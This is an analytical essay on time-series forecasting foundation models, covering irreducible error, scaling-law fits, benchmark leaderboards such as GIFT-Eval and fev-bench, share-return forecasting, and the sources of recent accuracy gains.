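Nobody knows how much of today's forecasting error is avoidable, and the proportion varies widely between series. Irreducible error is the error of the best possible forecaster given the same information, so it depends on the model's inputs as well as on the series. A stock's past returns barely help predict its return tomorrow, so most of the error there will remain whatever the model. A smoothly growing series can in principle be forecast perfectly, yet leading foundation models fail to do so.

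### A series that even a perfect model can barely forecast

Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows this rule exactly would predict 0.9^h times the latest value for h steps ahead. The noise that arrives in between is unknowable, so the error has a variance of

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(h−1) = (1 − 0.81^h) / 0.19

Someone who ignores the history and always guesses the long-run mean has an error variance of 1 / 0.19, or 5.26, at every horizon.

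| Steps ahead | Best possible forecast | Always guessing the mean | Gain from perfect modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 81% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 5.26 | 35% |
| 10 | 4.62 | 5.26 | 12% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 1.5% |

Ten steps ahead, perfect modelling lowers the error variance by only 12%, and the typical size of the error by 6%.

A benchmark score may not show how much of the error is unavoidable. This series has no seasonal pattern, so the seasonal naive forecast repeats the latest value, and its error variance ten steps ahead is 6.86. The perfect forecaster's average error is 82% of the naive forecast's. No model could therefore beat a relative MASE of 0.82 on this series, even though that score seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

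Language modeling also has a floor of error that no model can remove, and it makes up most of Chinchilla's loss. But a slightly lower loss can make a language model noticeably better at answering questions or writing code, whereas people who use forecasts usually care about the error itself. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the floor in forecasting to random fluctuations, changes in the environment and measurement noise. *QuitoBench* reports that how hard a series is to forecast depends more on its regularity, stability and signal-to-noise ratio than on the strength of its trend or seasonality.

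### What a floor does to a scaling curve

Suppose several hypothetical networks forecast the above series ten steps ahead. The smallest has an avoidable error of 1.00 on top of the floor of 4.62, and each tenfold increase in size halves the avoidable error. The last column shows the errors predicted by a power law without a floor, fitted to the two smallest networks.

| Relative size | Avoidable error | Total error | Power law without a floor |
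|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.87 | 4.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 4.69 | 3.87 |

For the network 1,000 times larger, the power law predicts an error below 4.62, the lowest error possible. It also makes the networks seem to improve slowly with size, because its exponent is 0.04, while the exponent for the avoidable error is 0.30. The exponents that Edwards and colleagues report may likewise be small because their fits include error that no model could remove.

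The formula of Dai and colleagues, in which ten times the parameters lower the error by about 3%, has no floor either. If 90% of the error is irreducible, that gain removes 30% of what any model could remove, but if half is irreducible, it removes 6%. A fitted floor can still overstate the irreducible error because it can include error caused by the networks' limits, as with TailDART's small models.

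In their theory of learning, Dai and colleagues split the variance of a forecast's error into three parts: noise, variation that the model lacks the capacity to predict, and uncertainty about the rule behind the series. A longer history would reduce that uncertainty, but an experiment that varies only model size cannot separate it from noise. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) gives an example of error from too short a history. On simulated series, automatic versions of two classical methods, ARIMA and ETS, failed worst when two seasonal cycles were not enough to fit a seasonal pattern.

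### Estimating the floor on real data

Nobody knows the true rule that generates real data, so researchers have to estimate the lowest possible forecasting error indirectly. *Predictability of Complex Systems* shows that the predictability of a series is equivalent to the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. Statisticians can approximate that rate without assuming a particular forecasting model.

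In *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a property of a series that predicts the lowest error deep models reach on it. They trained five model designs, including DLinear and PatchTST, separately on each of 940 series from the LOTSA archive. Every model forecast 96 values from the previous 96. For each series, they used the lowest of the five errors as an estimate of the lowest error deep models could reach.

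To measure complexity, the team cut each series into windows of 192 values, enough for one input and its forecast. They then used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each oscillation in each window. If A_i is the list of strengths in window i and Ā is the average list,

complexity = average of |A_i − Ā|² over all windows

A series that keeps repeating the same pattern has a complexity near zero. Across the 940 series, the lowest squared error roughly followed

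squared error ≈ exp(0.0053 × complexity) − 1

This gives an error of 0.30 for a complexity of 50 and 1.89 for a complexity of 200. The correlation between complexity and log(error + 1) was 0.78, so complexity accounts for about 60% of the variation in log(error + 1). Three older measures of predictability, which describe a series as a whole, showed no significant relationship with the error.

Wang and colleagues then used the curve to judge the standard benchmarks. On ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange, the lowest errors for nearly all variables were below the curve, so the researchers concluded that these datasets have probably reached their limits. The yearly improvement on ETT fell from 15% in 2022 to 3.5% in 2025. Many variables in Traffic were still above the curve, perhaps because traffic on one road depends on traffic elsewhere, which these models could not take into account.

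The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about saturation. The curve describes the typical best result of five models, so a series can fall below it and still have avoidable error. The models also received only 96 past values, and Huang and colleagues showed that carefully tuned linear models with other input lengths can beat neural networks on most of these datasets.

A series can also be complex without being random. A wave that grows by 1% each cycle has different strengths in every window, but its future is completely determined. When Wang and colleagues trained Time-MoE and Sundial on a larger share of complex series, both models improved on a benchmark of generated series. That would be surprising if complexity mostly measured noise.

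A simple model's success can show that at least part of a series is predictable. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares a fixed set of fitted baselines on the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, after transforming the series to remove drift. The baselines explained at least 30% of the variance on 65 tasks. A better model might explain more, so a low figure on the other tasks does not prove that their irreducible error is high.

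On those 65 tasks, TimesFM and Chronos forecasts had about three quarters of the amplitude of the actual values. This flattening is not necessarily a fault. In the example above, the best forecast ten steps ahead is 0.35 times the latest value, so a forecast that varied as much as the series would be less accurate.

### Share returns

Daily share returns may be the clearest case of a high floor. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, collected returns from 94 countries and regions between 1990 and 2023, measured in excess of the risk-free interest rate. They tested forecasts of the next day's return on American shares from 2001 to 2023, using

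R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared returns)

Always forecasting zero gives an R² of 0, and any worse forecast gives a negative R². The table shows results with 512 days of past returns as input.

| Model | Training data | R² | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, a combination of decision trees | American returns | −0.03% | 51.2% |
| Chronos, 710 million parameters | general | −1.37% | 51.0% |
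| TimesFM 2, 500 million | general | −2.80% | 49.8% |
| Chronos, 710 million | general, then American returns | −1.89% | 50.3% |
| Chronos, 46 million | American returns only | −0.59% | 51.4% |
| TimesFM, 20 million | American returns only | −14.75% | 51.1% |

None of these models beat a forecast of zero across all shares. CatBoost slightly beat that forecast on the smallest quarter of companies, with an R² of 0.59%, so past returns carry at least a little information.

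Larger Chronos models did not forecast better here. The general version with 20 million parameters had an R² of −0.75%, compared with −1.37% for the one with 710 million. Both added avoidable error by predicting movements that did not happen. With only five days of history, the larger model's R² fell to −47%.

Training on more varied data helped more. When Rahimikia and colleagues added returns from other countries and monthly data on company characteristics, the R² of the 20-million-parameter TimesFM model rose by 13.5 percentage points, to about −1.3%. The same amount of synthetic data gave comparable gains, so the benefit did not come only from the financial content.

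Slight predictability can still be valuable if a model ranks shares well. The team simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts each day and betting against the tenth with the lowest. Before trading costs, CatBoost earned 47% a year, the general Chronos model with 710 million parameters earned 20%, and the Chronos model trained only on American returns earned 37%. But the profits came mainly from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. CatBoost earned 126% a year on the smallest quarter of companies and 1.4% on the largest quarter. At a trading cost of 0.4%, the highest the team considered, every model they tested with costs lost money on average.

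Daily exchange rates seem similar, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no difference between thirteen methods on them. Volatility, the size of price movements, is easier to forecast because calm and turbulent periods tend to last. Yet *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that most foundation models did no better than a standard econometric model. Where they did worse, their extra error was avoidable, since the econometric model had less error on the same data.

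### Is a universal forecasting model a category error?

In *Position*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of scale will produce a universal forecasting model. In their view, developers treat time series as a modality, like images, when it is only a container for numbers. In a modality, some changes preserve meaning everywhere, such as moving a cat to another part of a picture. In time series, a change that is harmless in one field, such as rescaling, can matter in another, as *There is No "apple" in Timeseries* also points out.

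They conclude from this that no useful symmetry holds in every domain. A universal model would then have to learn from the full range of possible series, and the number of examples it needs could grow exponentially with the length of the series. They expect such a model to average over incompatible rules and act as a smoothing filter that uses a lot of compute.

In response to the idea of sending each series to a specialised part of the network, they point out that identical histories can have different causes. Their example is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a share price drifting upwards or a machine approaching a setting of 10. Their formula for the machine doesn't produce this history, because its steps shrink from the start (1, 2, 2.89, 3.68, 4.38), but a water tank that gains one unit an hour and holds five would fit. The share price's expected next value is 6, while the full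 tank stays at 5. If both are equally likely, a forecast of 5.5 minimises the expected squared error but is wrong for both. A larger network can't remove this error, but telling the model that the series comes from a tank could.

Outside events that can't be detected in the history, such as a sudden change in policy, also set a minimum error, which grows with the size and variability of those events. This point is the most convincing part of the argument, but it applies equally to a model trained on a single domain.

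The argument from symmetry is weaker. Any sequence of numbers could occur, but some are more likely than others, and a model can learn which patterns are common. Butera and colleagues showed that a model can also use the input to judge which rule applies. The exponential bound describes the worst case, and the improvements on unfamiliar datasets show that real series are easier to predict.

Yao and colleagues found that forecasts of new kinds of data improve with scale, but the position paper cites them for the opposite claim as part of its case for dismissing scaling laws. The paper also attributes much of the models' success to leaked test data, but leakage can't easily explain why Toto 2.0 improves with size.

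Xilin Dai is first author on both the critique and the unified scaling law paper, which was published eight months later. The later paper cites the critique and supports pretraining larger models. Its tests cover cloud computing, energy, the environment, transport, sales and health, but not finance, where the critique has its best evidence. The tests show that larger models do better on average, but they don't show that a universal model beats a specialised one of the same size.

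The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. In the critique, Dai and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps when a series has little history, and they support large models for groups of related domains, such as electricity demand and traffic. Training the same model design twice, once on data from all domains and once on the same amount of data from one such group, would test their preference.

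They also propose judging models by time-to-recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change before the error returns to its earlier average. This would reward fast adaptation. But if the change makes a series noisier, the lowest achievable error rises, and even a perfect forecaster's error might never return to that average.

### Errors that better models could avoid

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench to find error that is clearly avoidable. The benchmark uses 28 simple processes for which the ideal forecast is known, including straight lines, waves and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto had to forecast the next 48 values from the previous 208.

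Chronos-2 handled some of these tasks almost perfectly. On straight lines, its error was 1% of the error from guessing the historical mean. On exponential growth, where a perfect forecast was possible, its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value. Its forecasts there were too low and too smooth, and the actual series changed almost twice as much from step to step. All three models tended to forecast trends and cycles too close to the historical mean. Staying near the mean makes sense for noisy data but adds error when the pattern is clear.

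The models also failed to use leading indicators, which are series that move before the one to be forecast. The test indicator was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its past values included every value to be forecast. On random walks, adding the indicator lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error from repeating the last value.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues found the same weakness with real data. They forecast the flow of the Delaware River at one gauge using another about 100 miles away, with a lag of roughly 14 hours. They also gave the models NVIDIA's future share price as a leading indicator, which is artificial but makes the answer available. They compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter DLinear model trained on the data. The table shows MASE.

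| Task | Model | Without the indicator | With the indicator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| NVIDIA | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |
| NVIDIA | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |

Without the indicator, Chronos-2 forecast the river better than DLinear did, but the two models were about equal with it. In the NVIDIA test, DLinear's error with the indicator was less than half of Chronos-2's, so at least half of Chronos-2's error was avoidable.

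Further training can correct some of these failures. Training Chronos-2 on exponential series cut its percentage error on them by more than half, and training on noisy series with leading indicators lowered its error relative to simple forecasts by 24%. But training on the whole suite improved the average results by only 1% to 7%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the model's design prevents it from learning all the patterns at once, though they say longer or different training might help.

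### Lowering the floor with more information

Covariates can lower the irreducible error because they give a model information that the series' own past does not contain. The next movement of a random walk, for example, is unpredictable from its past. Yet when Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a covariate containing the target's future values, aligned with the steps to be forecast, its predictions were nearly perfect. The model can therefore use a covariate whose future values are known, though it struggles to use one whose past values help predict the target.

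The effect can be much larger than that of better modelling. Suppose the series in the first example is electricity demand and temperature causes 60% of the variance of its noise. A model of any size given only past demand can't get its error variance ten steps ahead below 4.62. Exact knowledge of the coming temperatures would lower that limit to 1.85. In practice, the model would receive a weather forecast. If that forecast captured half of the temperature's contribution at every step, the limit would be 3.24.

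Text can do the same when it describes an event that has not yet affected the numbers, such as a factory closing next Monday. In their critique, Dai and colleagues propose a system in which one component extracts such events from text, another selects a forecasting method, and a third produces the forecast. An announcement helps only if it arrives before the event and the system correctly estimates the event's effect.

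## Where have recent gains in forecasting accuracy come from?

Better training methods and data have improved forecasts more than larger models have. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, new versions of four model families reduced error by about 2% to 7%, with at most 2.5 times as many parameters. In Toto 2.0, the family with the steadiest gains from size, a hundredfold increase in parameters reduced error by 4%. It is harder to say which of the other changes mattered most, because developers usually make several at once.

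### The record since 2024

The table shows zero-shot scores on GIFT-Eval, relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Meyer and colleagues collected most of them in September 2026.

| Model | Date | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 2024 | 205 million | – | 0.808 |
| Sundial | 2025 | 128 million | 0.5590 | 0.7502 |
| Toto 1.0 | 2025 | 151 million | 0.5173 | 0.7501 |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 35 million | 0.4885 | 0.7158 |
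| TimesFM-2.5 | September 2025 | 231 million | 0.4903 | 0.7050 |
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 119 million | 0.4854 | 0.6978 |
| Moirai 2.0 | November 2025 | 11.4 million | 0.5164 | 0.7281 |
| Toto 2.0, second smallest | June 2026 | 22 million | 0.4963 | 0.7188 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | June 2026 | 2.45 billion | 0.4759 | 0.6956 |
| TiRex-2 | July 2026 | 82.5 million | 0.4781 | 0.6973 |
| TimesFM-3 | August 2026 | 331 million | 0.4557 | 0.6668 |
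| Granite PatchTST-FM | 2026 | 385 million | 0.4672 | 0.6846 |
| t0-beta | September 2026 | 256 million | 0.4738 | 0.6865 |
| Timestral, largest | October 2026 | 209 million | below 0.4557 | below 0.6668 |
| TAFSUT | November 2026 | 103 million | 0.4607 | 0.6690 |

The company NXAI developed TiRex and TiRex-2, and IBM developed Granite PatchTST-FM. Timestral's two largest models rank above TimesFM-3 on both measures, so TimesFM-3's scores set the limits for Timestral.

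The best models are not the largest. TiRex-2 has a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest Toto 2.0 model, but in September their CRPS scores were within 0.5% of each other. Developers also keep releasing new models. When Si Salem and colleagues downloaded the leaderboard on 24 November, TAFSUT ranked fourth on MASE and fifth on CRPS among 28 zero-shot releases with public weights.

### A new version compared with a larger model

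The next table compares the gain from a new version of a model with the gain from a larger model of the same version.

| Step | Parameters | Change in CRPS | Change in MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 to TimesFM-3 | 231 million to 331 million | −7.1% | −5.4% |
| Toto 1.0 to Toto 2.0 | 151 million to 313 million | −6.9% | −6.3% |
| Toto 1.0 to a small Toto 2.0 | 151 million to 22 million | −4.1% | −4.2% |
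| t0-alpha to t0-beta | 102 million to 256 million | −4.1% | −5.2% |
| TiRex to TiRex-2 | 35 million to 82.5 million | −2.1% | −2.6% |
| Larger model within Toto 2.0 | 22 million to 2.45 billion | −4.1% | −3.2% |
| Larger model within Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 million to 305 million | +2.7% | +2.1% |

TimesFM-3 has 1.4 times as many parameters as its predecessor. That increase should lower MASE by about half a per cent, according to the formula of Dai and colleagues. Google would have needed roughly 70 times as many parameters to get the whole 5.4% reduction from size.

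Datadog's 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model has a seventh as many parameters as the company's earlier Toto 1.0, but its forecast error, measured by CRPS, is 4.1% lower. Using 112 times as many parameters and about 50% more training data lowered CRPS by another 4.1%.

Chronos-2 and the second-largest Timestral model came out a year apart and are almost the same size, with 119 million and 123 million parameters. The Timestral model's CRPS is at least 6% lower than Chronos-2's, and its MASE is at least 4% lower. By contrast, *Timestral* reports that going from 123 million to 209 million parameters lowers MASE by only about 0.2%. On GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, the 28-million-parameter Timestral model has lower CRPS and MASE than the largest Toto 2.0 model, which is 90 times its size and four months older.

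Some developers now prioritize efficiency, as with Reverso and IBM's TTM-r3. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks*, TTM-r3 forecasts 15 to 50 times faster than the leading models and runs well without a graphics processor.

Part of the gain between versions may come from developers' growing familiarity with GIFT-Eval. Developers used its data to choose settings for Toto 2.0 and TAFSUT, for example. A newer benchmark, TIME, which appeared in February 2026, offers a partial check. TimesFM-3 led TIME when Google released the model, and Timestral leads it now, so their gains are not limited to GIFT-Eval. But t0-beta, which was third on GIFT-Eval in September, was fifth on TIME.

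### What developers changed

The scores alone don't show what caused the gains, because developers also use different data and amounts of computation. Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha on 540 billion values in 28 hours, using one machine with four graphics processors. The larger Toto 2.0 models processed more than nine times as many values. Experiments that change one thing at a time provide better evidence, although most use shorter training runs than those used for the released models.

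| Change | Tested on | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| predict many patches at once instead of the next one | Timer-S1 design | CRPS 5.9% lower |
| replace the training corpus | Chronos-Bolt and Kairos | MASE about 3% lower |
| learn all nine quantiles instead of interpolating from three | TAFSUT | CRPS 1.0% lower, MASE unchanged |
| blend training series | TAFSUT | MASE 0.6% to 1.5% lower |
| cut patches from 32 values to 16 | TAFSUT | MASE 0.9% to 1.4% lower |
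| reuse the first layer's attention values in later layers | TAFSUT | under 0.3% lower |

The training objective has the largest effect in this list, and many developers have switched to contiguous patch masking, in which a model learns to fill in runs of hidden patches. TiRex introduced the method, and Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and the t0 models all use it.

With Timestral, Mistral tried to remove a drawback of masking. Training a model to forecast patch 5 from patches 1 and 2 requires hiding patches 3 and 4, and masking also hides them when the model is trained to forecast patch 8. Timestral instead gives each patch two vectors during training. One holds the actual values and remains available to later forecasts, while the other is a blank for the model to fill in. This roughly doubles the number of vectors to process in training. It is unclear how much this improves accuracy, since Timestral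 also differs from its rivals in training data and input length.

CRPS can improve without better point forecasts. The main TAFSUT network predicts three quantiles, but GIFT-Eval scores nine. Si Salem and colleagues first interpolated the missing six, then trained a small extra component to predict them. This change improved CRPS but left the median forecast, and therefore MASE, unchanged. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 predict all nine quantiles directly.

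Architecture seems to matter less. IBM's PatchTST-FM is a plain transformer built from established techniques and trained on public data. Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that it matched or beat the leading specialised models on GIFT-Eval and TIME. The first Granite version has about 260 million parameters and, according to IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*, was among the top five replicable zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval in March 2026. The 385-million-parameter version was second in September. TiRex-2 processes time with recurrent layers instead of attention, and its scores are close to those of the transformers ranked near it.

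A design choice with a small average effect can have a large effect on particular data. Wen and colleagues trained their transformer with patches of 8, 16 and 32 values. On most data, results for the two shorter lengths differed by 1% to 2%. On readings taken every ten seconds, patches of 8 lowered CRPS by 24% at medium horizons and 10% at long ones, compared with patches of 16. On minute-by-minute data at long horizons, patches of 8 made CRPS about 6% worse. A developer who tests mainly on high-frequency monitoring data could therefore choose a different design from one who tests on sales data.

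Developers have also lengthened the input, as Mistral did in the second stage of Timestral's training. The same TAFSUT model, trained only on synthetic series, forecast better on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench when it received up to 32,768 values instead of 8,192. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found no further gain beyond roughly 4,000 values.

### What covariates add

GIFT-Eval has few covariates, so they explain little of the progress there. Google's own comparison supports this. When Jain and Sen tested TimesFM-3 on each series separately, without covariates or related series, it still matched or beat other models' average ranks on three benchmarks. Adding the extra information improved its ranks further.

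The gain can be much larger when a task has useful covariates, as 42 tasks in fev-bench do. Si Salem and colleagues found that adding covariates lowered TAFSUT's MASE by 11.2% on the tasks where the covariates' future values are known, as with planned promotions, and by 1.1% where only past values were available.

They achieved this with a separate component of 50 million parameters, which calculates a correction from the finished forecast, the history and the covariates. Although the team had trained it only on TAFSUT's forecasts, it also worked on those of seven other models. Their MASE was 6% to 10% lower when the component was given the covariates than when it ran without them. Chronos-2 and t0-beta did better still with their own methods of using covariates. On these tasks, adding a small component that supplied more information helped at least as much as most new versions did on GIFT-Eval.

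The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) reports that t0-beta beat the largest Toto 2.0 model on 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates, but on only 17 of the 58 without them. This suggests that the larger model's advantage lies in tasks where it has only a series' own past to forecast from. However, the two groups contain different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of covariates.

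### Ensembles, fine-tuning and computation at forecast time

Averaging the forecasts of several models can lower the error without training a larger one. Suppose two models' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the averaged forecast's error is then

(1 + ρ) / 2 × the variance of either model's error

If the errors of two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the forecasts lowers the error variance by 10% and the typical size of the error by about 5%. The correlation is usually high because the same unpredictable noise affects both forecasts. Averaging therefore works best with models that make different avoidable mistakes.

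Khwaja and colleagues combined ten models: all five sizes of Toto 2.0, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, FlowState and PatchTST-FM. For each input, decision trees weighted the models based on features such as seasonality. In June 2026 the combination ranked first on every GIFT-Eval measure, tying with another entry, TSOrchestra, on CRPS. It learned its weighting from the benchmark's training data, so the result was not zero-shot.

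The five Toto models together received 39% of the weight, and Chronos-2 received 32% by itself. Khwaja and colleagues present the Toto share as confirmation of the family's strength, but the average Toto model received only about a quarter as much weight as Chronos-2. Models with the same recipe probably make similar mistakes, so a second or third one adds less to an ensemble.

The fine-tuned version of the largest Toto 2.0 model did almost as well. It came second on the rank measures and third on CRPS and MASE, and it uses only one network to make a forecast.

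A single model can also use more computation for each forecast. Timestral runs its network twice, once on the series and once on the series with every sign reversed, then flips the second forecast back and averages the two. For horizons beyond 1,024 steps, the t0 models continue the series along five paths, one for each quantile, so that uncertainty about the near future carries over into the distant future. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes further pretraining that teaches a model to learn from example series supplied with the request. These methods multiply the computation per forecast by a small number, so even a gain of 1% or 2% could take less computation than the same gain from a much larger network.

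### Larger forecasting models or general agents?

In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, the pseudonymous forecaster shako (2026) expects pretrained forecasting models to find only limited uses. In shako's view, general AI agents will instead investigate each forecasting problem and fit something close to a structural model. A structural model describes a series as a sum of parts, such as a trend, a yearly cycle and the effect of promotions, and estimates each part from the data. Having built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, shako reports that running standard models on every series was never enough in production.

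In March 2026 the best models cut the error of the seasonal naive forecast on fev-bench by 35% to 40% and still lost to naive methods on some series. These small gains are the main evidence for shako's conclusion that the series contain little structure left to learn. Benchmarks also over-represent series that someone thought worth collecting and forecasting, so success on them may not show that patterns carry over between all kinds of data.

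Later results weaken part of this case. By September, t0-beta beat the seasonal naive forecast on all 100 fev-bench tasks, but that count uses a probabilistic measure on which the naive forecast is especially weak. In November, TAFSUT improved on the naive forecast by 48% on this measure but by 36% on MASE, so a gain of about a third still fairly describes point forecasts. The steady fall in error at a fixed model size is stronger evidence against the case, because it shows that the models of early 2026 still had more to learn. shako also cites DLinear's wins over transformers, but those came from training on small single datasets and are weak evidence about pretrained models.

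Khwaja and colleagues argue the opposite, that scaling now works for forecasting, and compare Toto 2.0 to GPT-2, the 2019 language model that preceded far larger ones. Their evidence is that the Toto 2.0 models improve fairly steadily with size, though they accept that classical methods still extrapolate simple signals more cleanly.

Timestral, a pretrained forecaster with 28 million parameters, overtook a model with 2.5 billion within months. This complicates both sides' arguments, because a developer doesn't need a giant network to lead, and a pretrained forecaster can lead without an agent to study each series.

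Meyer and colleagues note that the agentic entries on public forecasting leaderboards generally choose among pretrained forecasters or combine them. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for a factory, where Timestral would monitor thousands of sensors and an agent would investigate only the anomalies, using maintenance records and operators' notes.

An agent can look for information missing from the numbers, but its cost is hard to justify when there are a great many series to forecast. To test shako's prediction, researchers could give an agent and a pretrained model the same unpublished series and covariates, then compare their accuracy and cost. They should also let the agent use the pretrained model, since the best system may need both.

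### Consequences for builders, users and predictions of progress

These results are a reason for developers with a fixed budget to test changes to the objective, the data and the input length on small models before training a large one. A larger network can still add to the gains from those changes. The largest model in *Timestral* improves on the second largest by 0.2% with 1.7 times the parameters, which is less than the formula of Dai and colleagues predicts. The paper nevertheless presents this improvement as a reason to train bigger models.

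A recent small model is usually a better choice than an older large one. Within Timestral, the 28-million-parameter model is 3.6 times as fast as the largest on an ordinary server processor. Forecasting 100,000 series every 15 minutes takes about two processor cores with the smallest model and 32 with the largest. With computing requirements this low, a company can test several sizes on its own data, which matters because rankings change between datasets. For example, t0-beta has a lower error than Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval but beats it on only 43 of the 100 fev-bench tasks.

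Better accuracy may also bring less benefit than the percentages suggest. Macrocosm, a company that models the American power grid, tested t0-beta on hourly electricity prices in Texas. The Forecasting Company reports that the model's average error was 39% lower than the error from repeating the latest complete day's prices. In a trading simulation, the best strategy based on the model's forecasts earned $14.9 million, while always taking the same position, which requires no forecast, earned $11.8 million. Macrocosm picked the best strategy after seeing the results, so the forecasts' real advantage was probably smaller than this difference.

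In 2026, model size was a poorer predictor of accuracy in forecasting than the scaling of language models would suggest. Timer-S1, with 8.3 billion parameters, has a CRPS of 0.485 on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better, while the Timestral model with 28 million parameters scores below 0.476.

Extrapolating from the leaderboard is also risky. MASE fell by 14% from Chronos-Bolt to Chronos-2, then by 4% from Chronos-2 to TimesFM-3 ten months later. Progress may be slowing because models are approaching the irreducible error, or because the first models had flaws that were easy to fix. A scaling law can't be used to tell which, because it describes how accuracy changes as a single recipe is scaled up, and most of these gains came from changing the recipe.
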